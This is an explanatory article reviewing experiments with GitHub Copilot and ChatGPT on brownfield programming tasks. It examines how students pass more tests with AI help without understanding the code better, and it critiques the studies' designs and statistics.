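# The comprehension-performance gap: passing more tests with an AI assistant without understanding the code better

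## Passing tests and understanding code

Researchers have found that programmers with a generative AI assistant finish more of a task and write code that passes more tests, but understand the code no better than they do without one. Qiao and Haque (2025) named this pattern the comprehension-performance gap in *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming*, which reports their experiment with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that works inside a code editor.

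One participant, a graduate student listed as P15, had to add a feature to a web application that other people had written. With Copilot's help, P15 passed nine of the thirteen automated tests for the feature. The researchers then asked how particular pieces of the code worked, including how the application would behave differently if someone removed a given block. P15 got no points on these questions. P15 said Copilot had handled the smaller tasks and left room to think about the larger picture.

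Nine passes and no points can sit together because the tests examined the program and the questions examined the person.

### What a test establishes

An automated test is a small program that runs the code and checks one required behaviour, giving a pass or a fail. Suppose a shop works out its delivery charges with this function:

```python
def shipping(total, member):
    cost = 5
    if member or total > 50:
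        cost = 0
    return cost
```

The shop has two tests for it, and both pass. One checks that a non-member who orders goods worth 20 pays 5 for delivery, and the other checks that a non-member who orders goods worth 80 gets free delivery.

The two passing tests show little more than that the function gives the right answer for those two orders. Neither test involves a member, so if a programmer deleted the words `member or`, both tests would still pass, but every member with a small order would be charged for delivery. Neither test covers an order of exactly 50, which this function charges for, perhaps by mistake. A function that returned 5 for an order of exactly 20 and 0 for everything else would also pass. More tests would cover these cases, and real projects have far more than two, but a test suite always checks only a sample of a program's behaviour.

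Adding more tests also wouldn't show whether a person understands the code. Someone who wrote the function line by line and someone who pasted it in unread get the same two passes. But to say what would happen without the third and fourth lines, without running the code, a person has to have followed it far enough to see that every order would then cost 5 to deliver.

### What it means to understand code

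Nobody can observe understanding directly. In *Source Code Comprehension*, Wyrich (2023) points out that researchers have studied it for about fifty years but have rarely defined it, so it has meant whatever each experiment's tasks measured. Here, code comprehension, or understanding, means how well a person can say what code does, why it does it, where things are, and what a change would cause.

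Someone who can do this has a mental model of the program, a picture of its parts and behaviour that they use to reason about it. Most theories of how programmers build one date from the late 1970s and the 1980s. Ruven Brooks described top-down reading, in which the programmer guesses from the first clues what a program or one of its parts is for, looks in the code for signs that support the guess, and refines it until it matches the code. A well-chosen name such as `shipping` is one such sign. Shneiderman and Mayer described bottom-up reading, in which the programmer works out what a few statements do together, treats them as a single chunk, and joins chunks into larger ones until the whole program makes sense.

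Programmers read code both top-down and bottom-up. *The Relevance of Application Domain Knowledge* (Shaft and Vessey, 1998) reports that professionals generally read more top-down when they know the field the software serves, and more bottom-up when they don't. This is unsurprising, since readers who know payroll can make better guesses about payroll software.

Mental models also differ in what they contain, which matters more for the gap. As Wyrich recounts, Littman and colleagues separated static knowledge (what a program does) from causal knowledge (how its parts affect one another while it runs). They called a mental model strong if it held both and weak if it held only static knowledge. Answering a question about a removed block largely requires causal knowledge, so someone can describe an application's purpose well and still get the answer wrong.

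All of this takes seconds with five lines of code, but most programming consists of brownfield tasks, which involve adding to or changing an existing code base written by other people. Earlier studies cited by Qiao and Haque report that developers spend between 52% and 70% of their time understanding existing code. In *Asking and answering questions during a programming change task*, Sillito (2006) investigated what developers want to know during that time. The study covered newcomers making assigned changes to a medium-sized code base and industrial programmers making their own changes to code they already knew. Sillito catalogued 44 types of question and grouped them into four categories by the kind and scope of information needed to answer them.

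The categories correspond roughly to steps. Say the shop wants to charge members for heavy parcels. The programmer first needs to find a starting point, the `shipping` function, among perhaps thousands of others. Next they build outwards by asking which code calls it and where the value of `member` comes from. Then they need to understand how a group of connected parts works together, such as how the checkout combines prices, discounts and delivery. The broadest questions are about how these groups relate, for example whether the refund code relies on members never paying for delivery. A programmer who stops early may still make the heavy-parcel change correctly, but not understand why a refund is wrong a month later.

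### Why a working change used to count as evidence

Before AI assistants, a programmer who changed unfamiliar code had to find the right place, work out what the code there did, and write something that fitted. It seemed reasonable to infer that anyone who succeeded had understood the code, at least around the change. Some evidence supported this inference. Littman and colleagues found that programmers who systematically traced how data moved through a program built strong mental models and made the requested change more successfully than those who read only what they thought they needed.

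*Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023), by Peitek, Mucke and colleagues, can't show that people who change code successfully understand it, because nobody in the experiment changed any code. Qiao and Haque nevertheless cite it for the view that better understanding leads to better task performance. The 37 participants read up to 32 short pieces of Java code. They pressed a key once they thought they understood a piece, saw a sample input, and picked the output from four options. The researchers measured performance as correct answers per minute, so they were measuring comprehension itself. The study does give some reason to distrust the feeling of having understood. Participants were right only 74% of the time, and only 37% of the time on binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list (some of those errors may have been slips in mental calculation).

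*The Role of Cognitive Fit* (Shaft and Vessey, 2006) tested this much more directly, by measuring in the same people both how well they understood software and how well they changed it. Shaft and Vessey observed that earlier researchers had mostly assumed that more comprehension meant better changes, although maintainers often change software successfully without fully understanding it.

The researchers recruited 24 professionals who maintained accounting software in COBOL, a long-established business language, and gave each of them two programs of just over 400 lines. One ran a payroll, a familiar subject, and the other computed water-quality statistics, an unfamiliar one. For each program, participants studied the code for 15 minutes, answered 20 yes-or-no questions without looking at it, spent 35 minutes making a change, and then answered 20 more questions. The researchers scored the change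 out of 100, mainly by how much of it was complete. They measured the gain in comprehension as a share of the gain still possible, so someone who went from 60% to 70% correct had gained a quarter.

Half of the participants had to add another level of grouping to an existing report, which depends on knowing the order of the program's steps. The other half had to bring in a new input file and produce new information from it, which depends more on knowing what the program's parts are for. Shaft and Vessey expected people working in a familiar field to think of a program mainly in terms of what its parts are for, and people in an unfamiliar field to think of it mainly as a sequence of steps. They use the term "cognitive fit" for cases where the knowledge that dominates a person's mental model is also the knowledge the change requires.

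With cognitive fit, participants whose comprehension improved more also tended to make better changes to the program. The correlations were 0.49 and 0.52, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Without cognitive fit, the correlations were −0.30 and −0.35, so participants who learned more about the program while they worked tended to complete less of the change. Shaft and Vessey could not explain performance by how much participants understood at the start or at the end. In 10 of the 48 sessions, comprehension scores fell while the participant was changing the program.

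Each of those four correlations is based on only twelve people, too few to be strong evidence on its own. The contrast between fit and lack of fit is better supported (p = 0.007). It may partly reflect limited time, since reading left less time for making the change and the scoring rewarded progress. Shaft and Vessey similarly suggest that the two tasks compete for attention when they require different knowledge.

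Even before AI assistants, task performance was only a limited guide to how well programmers understood the code. A working change was decent evidence that a programmer knew something about the code near it, but weak evidence that they understood the rest of the program.

The maintainers in 2006 could not skip the code altogether, because each of them had to decide where the new lines belonged and write them. Qiao and Haque describe how a programmer can avoid this by stating the desired behaviour, having the assistant find and modify the relevant code, and judging the result by running the tests. Their data cannot establish how many participants worked this way, but one, P17, reported pasting the requirements into Copilot, receiving the necessary changes and gaining no understanding from it.

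How much of the code a programmer still handles directly depends on the kind of assistant. With a chatbot, the programmer decides what to copy from the chat and where to put it. Autocomplete suggests the next lines while the programmer types. A coding agent edits the files itself, so the programmer may never open the ones it changed.

### Three patterns

Experiments in this area compare people who have an assistant with people who don't, or the same people with and without one. "Understanding did not rise" therefore means that understanding was no higher with the assistant than without it. Participants in both conditions may have learned a good deal about the code.

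In one pattern, performance improves while understanding stays level, as in Qiao and Haque's Copilot experiment. The assistant does not measurably reduce understanding, but better task results no longer come with better understanding, so a teacher or manager who judges understanding by test results will overestimate it. In a small experiment, "level" usually means that the researchers could not detect a difference, so understanding could still have fallen or risen modestly.

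In another pattern, performance goes up and understanding goes down. This is a stronger claim, and supporting it requires a drop in understanding too large to attribute to chance. It is the only one of the three patterns in which the programmer trades some understanding for better results. Whether that trade is good depends on whether anybody will need to work on the code later.

Performance can also stay level while understanding goes down. This case raises the same worry as the comprehension-performance gap, though it strictly falls outside it because performance doesn't improve. It is the worst of the three cases for programmers, because they understand less and perform no better.

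A finding that AI did not help understanding is easily misreported as evidence that AI "harms understanding."

### Understanding code and having a skill

A second distinction is between failing to understand particular code and failing to gain a skill that carries over to code the person has never seen. A programmer who understands `shipping` can say what it does with a member's order and what would break if it changed. Skills include finding bugs and using a particular library (a collection of ready-made code for some purpose).

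Programming skill and understanding of a particular program don't always go together. An excellent programmer on the first day of a new job doesn't yet understand the employer's code. A beginner who has spent a week on one small program may know it thoroughly but be unable to write another. Experience doesn't guarantee quick comprehension either. Peitek and colleagues found that participants' years of programming correlated at only 0.15 with their rate of correct answers, while their ratings of themselves against their peers correlated at 0.59.

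A skilled programmer who doesn't understand some code can usually fix that by reading it for a few hours. Someone who never acquired the skill can't fix the problem that way, and will have it again in the next project. Experiments on AI assistance have measured understanding by asking people about code they had just changed, and skill by testing them without help on something they were supposed to have learned. Someone who scores low on questions about one web application has not necessarily become a worse programmer, and a person may still understand the code they handed in despite a low score on a test of a new library.

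## The Copilot experiment that named the gap

P15 took part in the second of two Copilot experiments at Oregon State University. Students in both experiments added the same features to the same web application and ran the same automated tests, but only the second experiment included questions about the code. Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025) reported the first in *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*. They recorded ten undergraduates extending the application with and without Copilot, then interviewed them.

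The ten students were in their third or fourth year, had top grades in web development and had completed at least one sizeable web project. Eight had never used Copilot, and the other two had barely tried it. The application let users log in, change their settings and keep a set of records. It had 3,818 lines of code, roughly half of them JavaScript, which controls how a web page behaves, and most of the rest HTML, which describes what is on the page. That is small for commercial software, but too much to read carefully in half an hour.

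Each student added two features. Add Distance is a form field where the user enters a distance and switches between miles and kilometres, and Add Picture lets the user choose a profile picture. The researchers made the features as similar as they could so that they could fairly compare each student's work on the two. Both features take three steps: put the new elements on the form, make them respond to the user, and save what the user entered. A correct solution takes 80 lines of code for Add Distance and 71 for Add Picture. Each feature has 13 tests, four for each of the first two steps and five for the last. Students had 30 minutes per feature, and the clock stopped while they read instructions.

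Every student built one feature without Copilot and then the other with it. Copilot at the time offered a chatbot in a side panel and autocomplete in the editor, so students mostly still had to decide where its code should go. (One of the ten also had a new function that inserted code from the chat directly.)

Students took 35% less time on average to finish the first step with Copilot, 837 seconds compared with 1,286 without it. The p-value was 0.04, meaning that if Copilot made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. The researchers timed only the first step because it was the only one all ten students completed. With Copilot, the average number of tests passed also rose by half, from 4.2 to 6.3 (p = 0.01).

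The researchers also analyzed the recordings second by second. Students spent 30% of their time writing code without Copilot and 20% with it, and time spent looking things up on the web fell from 14% to 2%. They spent the time they saved mainly on writing prompts and reading Copilot's responses. Time spent reading the application's own code fell from 27% to 22%, but that difference could easily be chance, so it isn't clear that Copilot replaced any of this reading.

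In the interviews, students disagreed about whether Copilot had helped them understand the application. One found it easier to see where to make a change, and another found it easier to get to know the code base. A third, one of the better performers, said Copilot "just kind of gave me the answer" and hadn't necessarily helped with understanding. A fourth suspected that someone who doesn't understand a code base might be slightly better off without Copilot, "because you're thinking more about what needs to go where."

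Shihab and colleagues concluded that students may be gaining speed at the expense of understanding. On the project page for *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, they call this a "productivity-learning tension". But their only evidence was what students told them, and people are poor judges of whether they have understood code. Peitek and colleagues found that participants who thought they understood a piece of code got a quarter of the answers wrong.

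### Adding questions about the code

Yunhan Qiao, Md Istiak Hossain Shihab, Summit Haque and Christopher Hundhausen (2025) repeated the experiment with a comprehension test after each feature. All four had worked on the first experiment.

This time the participants came from an online graduate course in software engineering, and nearly all had a grade average of at least 3.7 out of 4. They knew AI assistants much better than the undergraduates had, with ten of the 15 in the final sample using generative AI daily or weekly. They worked without anyone watching, recording their screens and thinking aloud. A code editor extension enforced the time limits and task order.

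After a short tutorial, each student spent up to 30 minutes on the first feature without Copilot and then had 10 minutes to answer questions. The student then worked on the second feature with Copilot and answered a second set of questions, under the same time limits, before filling in a survey comparing the two halves. As in the first experiment, the researchers varied which feature came first, but Copilot always came second.

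Each set had eight questions, seven of them multiple-choice. The examples in the table come from the set for Add Picture and mostly concern `editProfile.js`, which contains code for editing a user's profile.

| Category | Example of what students had to do | Questions | Points in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System objective | Say what the functions in `editProfile.js` do for the user | 1 | 2 |
| Implementation | Pick the files to change so that the profile form shows a new error message | 2 | 2 |
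| Bug | Pick the function to look at when answer fields fail to reset after the user leaves a dialog | 2 | 4 |
| Reverse engineering | Say how the application would behave without a particular block of code | 2 | 4 |
| Open-ended | Explain how the functions that reset, populate and update a profile work together | 1 | 3 |

The questions cover most of what it means to understand code, and the reverse-engineering ones depend most on causal knowledge.

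The sample questions are also mainly about code that was there before the students started. A student could write the whole picture feature by hand, understand every line of it, and still not know how the existing reset function works. Low scores therefore show that students didn't understand the surrounding application very well. They are weaker evidence of whether students understood the code they had just added, either by typing it themselves or by pasting it from Copilot.

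The scoring looks careful. On questions with several right answers, students lost points for wrong selections, which discouraged ticking every option. Two researchers graded the open-ended answers independently and agreed closely.

### The results, version by version

Qiao and colleagues have released three versions of their findings. The first, from November 2025, introduced the term "comprehension-performance gap", and the latest is from 2026.

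| | Students | Tests passed without Copilot (of 13) | Tests passed with Copilot (of 13) | Comprehension without Copilot | Comprehension with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shihab and colleagues | 10 | 4.2 | 6.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Qiao and colleagues, November 2025 | 18 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Qiao and colleagues, 2026 | 15 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 7.86 | 7.27 |

The sample shrank from 18 to 15 students between versions of the paper, but the averages barely changed. In the latest version, the researchers say these 15 students provided valid data and that three of them came from the pilot study. This suggests that the researchers set aside some data they had originally used.

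Copilot appeared to have a large effect on performance. In the 2026 figures, students finished the first step in 632 seconds with Copilot and 1,281 without it. Their results without Copilot were almost identical to those of the undergraduates in the first experiment, who took 1,286 seconds and also passed 4.2 tests.

The average student with Copilot passed 7.2 tests, which is still far from finishing. The first two steps have eight tests together, so that student had roughly made the new form elements respond to the user but hadn't yet made the application save anything. The average student without Copilot had got about as far as putting the elements on the form.

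Comprehension scores did not rise with these gains. The average was 0.59 points lower with Copilot, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more often than not (p = 0.59, the same number by coincidence). The students performed better with Copilot but seemed to understand the application about equally well with or without it, though 15 people is a small sample.

The average comprehension score was also slightly lower with Copilot in the first version, but that isn't separate evidence of a decline, because the versions cover largely the same students.

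The maximum score also differs between versions of the paper. In the first version, the researchers gave it as 13, although the points for the five categories add up to 15. An intermediate revision, which already had 15 students, still used 13, so the researchers reported average scores of 61% without Copilot and 55% with it. The latest version gives the total as 15, which would make the averages about 52% and 48%. The comparison between the two conditions stays the same, since students answered the same number of questions in both. With either total, students who had spent half an hour working on the application by hand still missed a large share of the points, so working without Copilot did not give them a good understanding of the code.

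The survey answers fit the scores. Ten of the 15 students said Copilot hadn't helped them understand the code base better. Some found its answers too narrowly focused on a particular snippet to explain how the whole application worked. Students had mostly used it to produce code rather than to explain it.

### Knowing where, but not how?

Comprehension scores did not differ significantly between the two conditions in any of the five categories. For each student, the researchers then calculated how many more tests the student passed with Copilot than without it, and how much the student's score in each category changed. They checked whether students with a bigger gain in tests passed also had a bigger gain in comprehension.

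For the reverse-engineering questions, which ask how the application would behave without some piece of code, the correlation was −0.57 (p = 0.026). Students whose test results improved most with Copilot tended to gain least, or lose most, on these questions. For the implementation questions, which ask where to make a change, the correlation was 0.50 (p = 0.06). The other three correlations were between −0.22 and 0.16.

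In the intermediate revision, Qiao and colleagues drew a strong conclusion from this. They wrote that Copilot introduces a trade-off, because it helps people understand what to change and where, but they rely on it to follow the code's logic. On that basis, they recommended that courses concentrate on training "systems-level thinkers" and spend less effort on low-level details.

The story may be true, but the numbers are too weak to support it. The more correlations researchers calculate, the more likely it is that one will look strong by chance. If there were no real relationships, five independent correlations would have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of including at least one with a p-value below 0.05.

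In the latest version, the researchers allow for this with the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which sets a stricter threshold the more comparisons there are. With *m* comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below

0.05 / (*m* × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*m*)),

unless one of the larger ones passes a threshold of its own. For five comparisons this comes to 0.05 / (5 × 2.283), or about 0.0044. The p-value of 0.026 is nearly six times too high, and none of the others pass either. This correction is a strict one, but the result would also fail the simpler Bonferroni method, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons and so requires 0.01. The researchers now call the category results exploratory.

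The scores are also rather crude. Each set had only two reverse-engineering questions, so a single answer could change a student's score substantially. In the intermediate revision, the researchers report that reverse-engineering scores fell by 6.67%. If that is a share of the four points available to each student, the 15 students lost four points in total, equivalent to two fully correct answers.

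Measuring changes has problems, some of which the researchers point out. A student who passed many tests without Copilot had less room to improve with it. A student who got no reverse-engineering points the first time couldn't do worse the second time. An unusually good score on a two-question test is likely to be followed by a lower one even if nothing has changed, because some of the first score was luck.

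### What the students said

The students' remarks support the idea of a trade-off more convincingly than the correlations do. P11, who passed seven tests without Copilot, described having to "go through files properly" and found it hard to figure everything out. P20 said it took a while to find parts of the code because some files were so large.

Students who did well with Copilot described a different experience. P36 said the work came down to "copy and pasting the first solution it gave", and that this solution was right. P26 passed eight tests with a comprehension score of only 4.5, and reported being much faster but not fully engaged with the code. P17 pasted the requirements into Copilot, felt no better informed afterwards, and passed 11 of the 13 tests.

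These remarks are good evidence that some students delegated the reasoning to Copilot and accepted code that passed the tests, but weaker evidence that delegating made them understand the code less. P15's zero on the reverse-engineering questions has the same limitation, because it suggests that Copilot lowered the score only if P15 did better on the equivalent questions without it.

Going through files properly does not guarantee understanding them, either. P11 described making an effort, but the average scores without Copilot suggest that much of this effort went into getting the feature to work rather than learning how the rest of the application worked.

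### Copilot always came second

The biggest problem with the design is that every student worked without Copilot first, so by the time they got it they had already spent half an hour in the same code base. The researchers chose this order to see how students program before an assistant has influenced them. Half of the students had Copilot for Add Distance and half for Add Picture, which prevents an easier feature from distorting the results but doesn't control for practice.

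Practice may well have raised the number of tests passed. The two features are comparable because they follow the same three steps, but this also means that a student who had already added a field to one form knew roughly how to approach the next. If practice added one test, Copilot accounts for only two of the three additional tests that students passed in the second half. Practice is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since other controlled experiments cited by Qiao and colleagues also found that programmers finish faster with Copilot, but how much it explains is unknown. Shihab and colleagues had the same problem and acknowledged that they had done nothing to offset the learning effect.

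The consequences for comprehension are less obvious. Suppose that an extra half-hour in the application is worth one point on the second test. Students would then have scored about 8.9 if Copilot made no difference. They scored 7.3, so Copilot would have lowered their scores by about 1.6 points, and it would be wrong to say that understanding stayed level. Suppose instead that tiredness took one point off their scores. They would then have scored about 6.9 if Copilot made no difference, so Copilot would have helped slightly.

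Qiao and colleagues have changed their minds about which of these is more plausible. In the intermediate revision, they argued that longer exposure to the code should have improved comprehension with Copilot but hadn't. On that view, the order makes the lack of improvement more striking. In the latest version, they say familiarity and fatigue could push scores in opposite directions, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

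The later, more cautious position is the right one. Students may have grown tired in a session of nearly two hours with nobody watching. They had also just answered one set of questions and could guess that another was coming, which may have made them read more attentively the second time. The earlier argument still has some force, because it would be odd if students learned nothing about an application from spending more time in it.

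Starting half of the students with Copilot would have helped, but those students would have had a finished or partly finished example to imitate when they built the second feature, so Copilot could still have influenced their work without it. A separate group that built both features by hand might have been a better addition. Any change between that group's first and second scores would come from practice, fatigue and knowing what to expect, and the researchers could have subtracted it from the change in the Copilot group.

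### Nobody asked the students to understand the code

The students had to complete the features. In the first experiment, the task sheets listed which files to edit and defined a task as done once all its tests passed. Qiao and colleagues list only small changes to that procedure, for delivering instructions online and enforcing the time limits, so the graduate students probably worked from very similar sheets.

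A student with those instructions has every reason to paste in code that works and move on. This applies to both conditions, so it doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it means the experiment measured how much people learned about a code base while trying to do something else. They had to learn a certain amount to make any progress without Copilot, but could get further with it while learning less, unless they chose to read more than the task required.

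The researchers say the results might differ if programmers knew they would later have to explain, debug or extend the code. One participant thought Copilot might have helped their understanding more if they had used it differently. The students who understood more tended to switch more often between writing code and inspecting it, but they may have been better programmers to begin with.

The task sheets may also have made it less clear what the implementation questions measured, because the file names on a sheet would have spared students part of the search for a starting point. Qiao and colleagues note that the questions also can't distinguish students who found the relevant code themselves from those who learned its location from Copilot. A correct answer shows that a student knew where to make a change, but not that they could find the right place in another application.

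The situation is still realistic, since many programmers work to a deadline and aren't asked to understand anything beyond the change they're making. But the experiment can't show how Copilot affects someone who is trying to learn a code base.

### From "gap" to "decoupling"

After the first version, the researchers began to write about a "comprehension-performance decoupling" instead of a gap. The latest version is titled *Faster but Not Wiser*, and in the rest of the title the researchers claim that Copilot "decouples" performance from comprehension. Decoupling is a different claim from a gap and needs different evidence.

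The gap is in the averages: with Copilot, the average number of tests passed went up but the average comprehension score didn't. Decoupling means that students who pass more tests generally understand more when they work without an assistant, but not when they work with one.

A gap can exist without decoupling. If Copilot helped every student pass exactly three more tests and left every comprehension score unchanged, the students' ranking by tests passed would stay the same, and test results would predict understanding as well as they did without Copilot. A teacher would need to raise the number of tests that counts as a good result, but could still use test results to tell which students understood more.

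Researchers would need to find a link between performance and comprehension without Copilot, and a weaker link or none with it, to show that Copilot decouples the two. In the first version, the correlation between tests passed and comprehension was 0.35 without Copilot and −0.25 with it. Neither is statistically significant, because with 18 people a correlation has to be at least about 0.47 in either direction to pass the usual threshold.

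The change from positive to negative is in the direction we would expect from decoupling, and a larger experiment might confirm it. But the researchers never established that performance and comprehension were linked when these students worked by hand, so they can't show that Copilot broke the link. Their claim that the two normally go together relies on earlier research, including Shaft and Vessey's experiment with COBOL maintainers. That experiment only partly supports the claim, because maintainers whose understanding grew more made better changes only when the task suited the way they thought about the program.

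In the intermediate revision, Qiao and colleagues reported an overall correlation of −0.29 (p = 0.29) between performance and comprehension, and took it as a sign that the traditional relationship no longer holds when people program with generative AI. In the latest version, they warn that with so few participants, a nonsignificant correlation is not evidence that the two are independent. This warning is hard to reconcile with their claim in the title that Copilot decouples them.

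"Gap" was the better word because the students passed more tests when they had Copilot, but their scores on questions about the application didn't improve. It is still unclear whether their test results also became a worse guide to which of them understood the code.

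## Two more experiments on changing unfamiliar code

Every student in the Copilot experiment worked with Copilot second, after half an hour in the same application, so practice could also have helped them. A between-subjects design, in which different people work with and without an assistant, avoids this problem. But the two groups may differ in ability by chance, and in a small group one very good programmer can change the result.

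One team of ten researchers has run two experiments of this kind. *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding through the AIRELI Persona Taxonomy* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 21 participants. *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (Anderson, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) describes one with ten participants. Both experiments used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the assistant worked only as a chatbot.

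### The same task in different sessions

Participants worked on a web application built from a template for online shops. It had a front end, the part users see, and a back end, which stores their accounts in a database. Registration didn't work yet, and participants had to connect the two parts so that a new user could fill in the form, the back end would save the account, and the site would show a confirmation.

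This meant changing at least five files. The code base in the ten-person study had about 35,000 lines, roughly nine times as many as the application in the Copilot experiment. Written instructions pointed to the relevant files, so participants could skip much of the search for a starting point. They still had to work out how those files depended on one another.

The papers appear to describe separate sessions, although they have the same ten authors and their experiments share a template and a registration task. Alakmeh and colleagues paid participants 50 US dollars for up to two and a half hours and gave them a second task after registration. Anderson and colleagues paid 35 Canadian dollars for three hours, set only the registration task, and asked participants to think aloud.

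At least one session seems to have been part of only one of the experiments. In the ten-person study, P9 finished registration in 29 minutes. In the larger experiment, Alakmeh and colleagues report that the fastest times came from the three people who finished both tasks. They averaged 52 minutes on registration, with a standard deviation of only 9.5 minutes, so none of them could have taken 29 minutes. However, neither paper cites the other, and some students may have taken part in both experiments.

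The two experiments are separate sets of data but not independent confirmation of each other, because if the registration task is unusually easy or hard for ChatGPT, that affects both.

### Twenty-one developers

Alakmeh and colleagues recruited 21 bachelor's and master's students with an average of 1.4 years of professional experience. They randomly assigned 11 to work on registration with ChatGPT and the other ten to work on it with only ordinary web resources. Everyone then had to make the login work without ChatGPT or the web. Login is similar enough to registration that understanding the earlier code should help, but different enough that copying it would not work.

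After each task, participants sketched the parts of the system relevant to it and how they were connected. They also answered multiple-choice questions about implementation details. Each question had four statements, some plausible but false, and participants could choose "I don't know" instead of guessing. These questions were about the parts of the system involved in the task, whereas the questions in the Copilot experiment were mostly about existing code.

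The average comprehension score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 with ChatGPT and 0.62 without it. Six of the 11 participants with ChatGPT finished registration, compared with four of the ten without it. Three people finished the login, one with ChatGPT and two without it.

So understanding was about the same with or without AI, as in the Copilot experiment, but it isn't clear that performance improved. If ChatGPT made no difference, a split at least as uneven as six of 11 against four of ten would occur by chance about two-thirds of the time. Counting only finished changes also misses partial progress, because somebody who gets four of the five files right scores the same as somebody who never starts. Qiao and colleagues could detect smaller improvements because they counted passed tests and compared each student's results with and without AI.

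"About level" is also a loose description. Individual scores varied so widely that a 95% confidence interval for the difference (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) runs from 0.26 lower with ChatGPT to 0.20 higher. ChatGPT could have lowered these students' scores by a quarter of the scale, or raised them by a fifth of it, and an experiment of this size could easily have missed the effect.

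### Three ways of relying on AI

Alakmeh and colleagues argue that participants differed widely in ways the averages don't show. They reviewed each participant's screen recording, code, chat log, answers and sketches to assess whether the person could understand the relevant parts of the system, plan the change, and carry it out. They sorted the participants into three personas, which they call the AIRELI taxonomy (short for "AI reliance").

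Self-sufficient developers could do all of this themselves and used AI, if they had it, to save time. Understanding-gated developers formed their own understanding of the system and made their own plan, but tended to need help writing and debugging the code. AI-steered developers relied on AI to decide what to do next. When they had ChatGPT, they typically asked it for a plan and pasted in the code.

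The published counts make it possible to work out how each persona did in each group:

| Persona | Finished registration with ChatGPT | Finished registration without ChatGPT | Finished login without help | Average comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.73 |
| Understanding-gated | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 0.76 |
| AI-steered | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0.36 |

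With ChatGPT, four of the five AI-steered developers finished registration, compared with one of the five understanding-gated developers. The understanding-gated developers scored about twice as high on comprehension, but many of them lost time questioning ChatGPT's suggestions and debugging, while the AI-steered developers pasted the suggestions and moved on. Without ChatGPT, none of the AI-steered developers finished anything.

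This looks like the decoupling that Qiao and colleagues proposed but couldn't demonstrate. Among people working by hand, those who understood more were more likely to finish, but among people with ChatGPT they weren't. However, the researchers sorted developers using case files that already contained their comprehension scores and task results. A sketch score above 3.5 out of 4 was even one of the signs of self-sufficiency. Because the researchers identified AI-steered developers partly by their poor performance, it is no surprise that these developers had low scores, or that the ones without ChatGPT made no progress.

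Seven of the eight AI-steered developers drew sketches that were incomplete or wrongly connected, and most scored zero for the connections. Four of the eight finished registration so, regardless of the sorting, at least three got a change working across five or more files but drew a faulty picture of how its parts fit together.

The AI-steered developers don't seem to have overestimated how well they understood the code. When asked how confident they would be about making a similar change in the same code base, they gave an average of 1.9 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for the self-sufficient developers.

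The experiment doesn't show that relying on ChatGPT prevented the AI-steered developers from understanding the code. Three of the eight worked without AI, so the researchers inferred their reliance from other signs, which in unclear cases included remarks such as "I can't do anything without AI." They acknowledge that poor work without AI may come from a lack of skill as well as from a habit of relying on AI, and that earlier expertise is a major factor. Someone may well turn to ChatGPT because they can't follow the code.

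If habit is part of the explanation, it also complicates the comparison between groups. Taking ChatGPT away from people who normally use it doesn't show how they would have worked if they had learned without it. Part of any advantage for the ChatGPT group may come from the other group losing a familiar tool.

### What the login task adds

The login task should show whether participants learned anything useful from registration, but the results are less informative than they look because 18 of the 21 failed. The four AI-steered developers who had finished registration with ChatGPT failed, but so did all ten understanding-gated developers, who had understood the system well.

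One reason is that the session lasted at most two and a half hours, so anyone who spent nearly two hours on registration had little time left for the login. One understanding-gated developer had the login itself working but ran out of time while setting up the tokens that keep a user logged in.

The other reason is that the login task required skill as well as understanding. Several understanding-gated developers knew which parts had to communicate but got stuck on practical matters such as using the database library or handling replies that arrive after a delay. Failing the task is therefore weak evidence that a person didn't understand the application.

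### Ten people thinking aloud

The participants in the ten-person study were advanced students who had worked as junior developers for an average of 2.6 years. Five could use ChatGPT and the web, and five could use only the web. At the end, they answered questions about the code base and sketched the system. Two researchers combined each participant's answers and sketch into a single rating. A high rating required an accurate picture of the system and detailed knowledge of the code. A medium rating meant a gap in one of these, and a low rating meant gaps in both.

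| Comprehension | Finished with ChatGPT | Finished without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Medium | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Low | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| All | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Three people finished with ChatGPT and one without it, but the two groups' ratings were identical. This matches the pattern in the Copilot experiment, but a three-point scale can only reveal large differences, and most ratings were in the middle. Across both ChatGPT experiments, nine of 16 people finished registration with ChatGPT and five of 15 without it. Even if no one took part twice, chance would produce a difference that large more than a quarter of the time.

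Anderson and colleagues focus on the participants with medium ratings, and suggest that ChatGPT lets people with a partial understanding complete work that similar people can't complete alone. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a paper on how software engineering students experience relying on AI, treats this as a finding that people can succeed at a task without fully understanding the code. The idea is plausible and consistent with the larger experiment, but the evidence here comes from only six people. Two of the three with ChatGPT finished, and none of the three without it did.

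The sketches varied as much within the ChatGPT group as between the groups. Among those who had ChatGPT, P2 drew all the key components and their connections, while P3 left out many components and got some of the connections wrong. P10 finished the task with ChatGPT but left out a few key components, and P9, who worked without it, drew a more complete sketch.

P9 was also the fastest of the ten and needed only two web searches. Before changing anything, P9 tried out the existing site and traced what the code did from the registration window onwards. When P9 later met an unfamiliar feature of the programming language, P9 could use the trace to work out what data the code had to return.

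Participants with ChatGPT spent about the same share of their time trying to understand things as those without it (69% and 67%). The researchers classified each stretch of the recordings as understanding, planning, acting or looking back. They counted asking ChatGPT questions as understanding, along with reading code, so the two groups may have spent that time quite differently. The groups differed more clearly in planning. All five people without ChatGPT outlined their steps themselves, compared with one of the five who had it.

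### Where ChatGPT helped and where it misled

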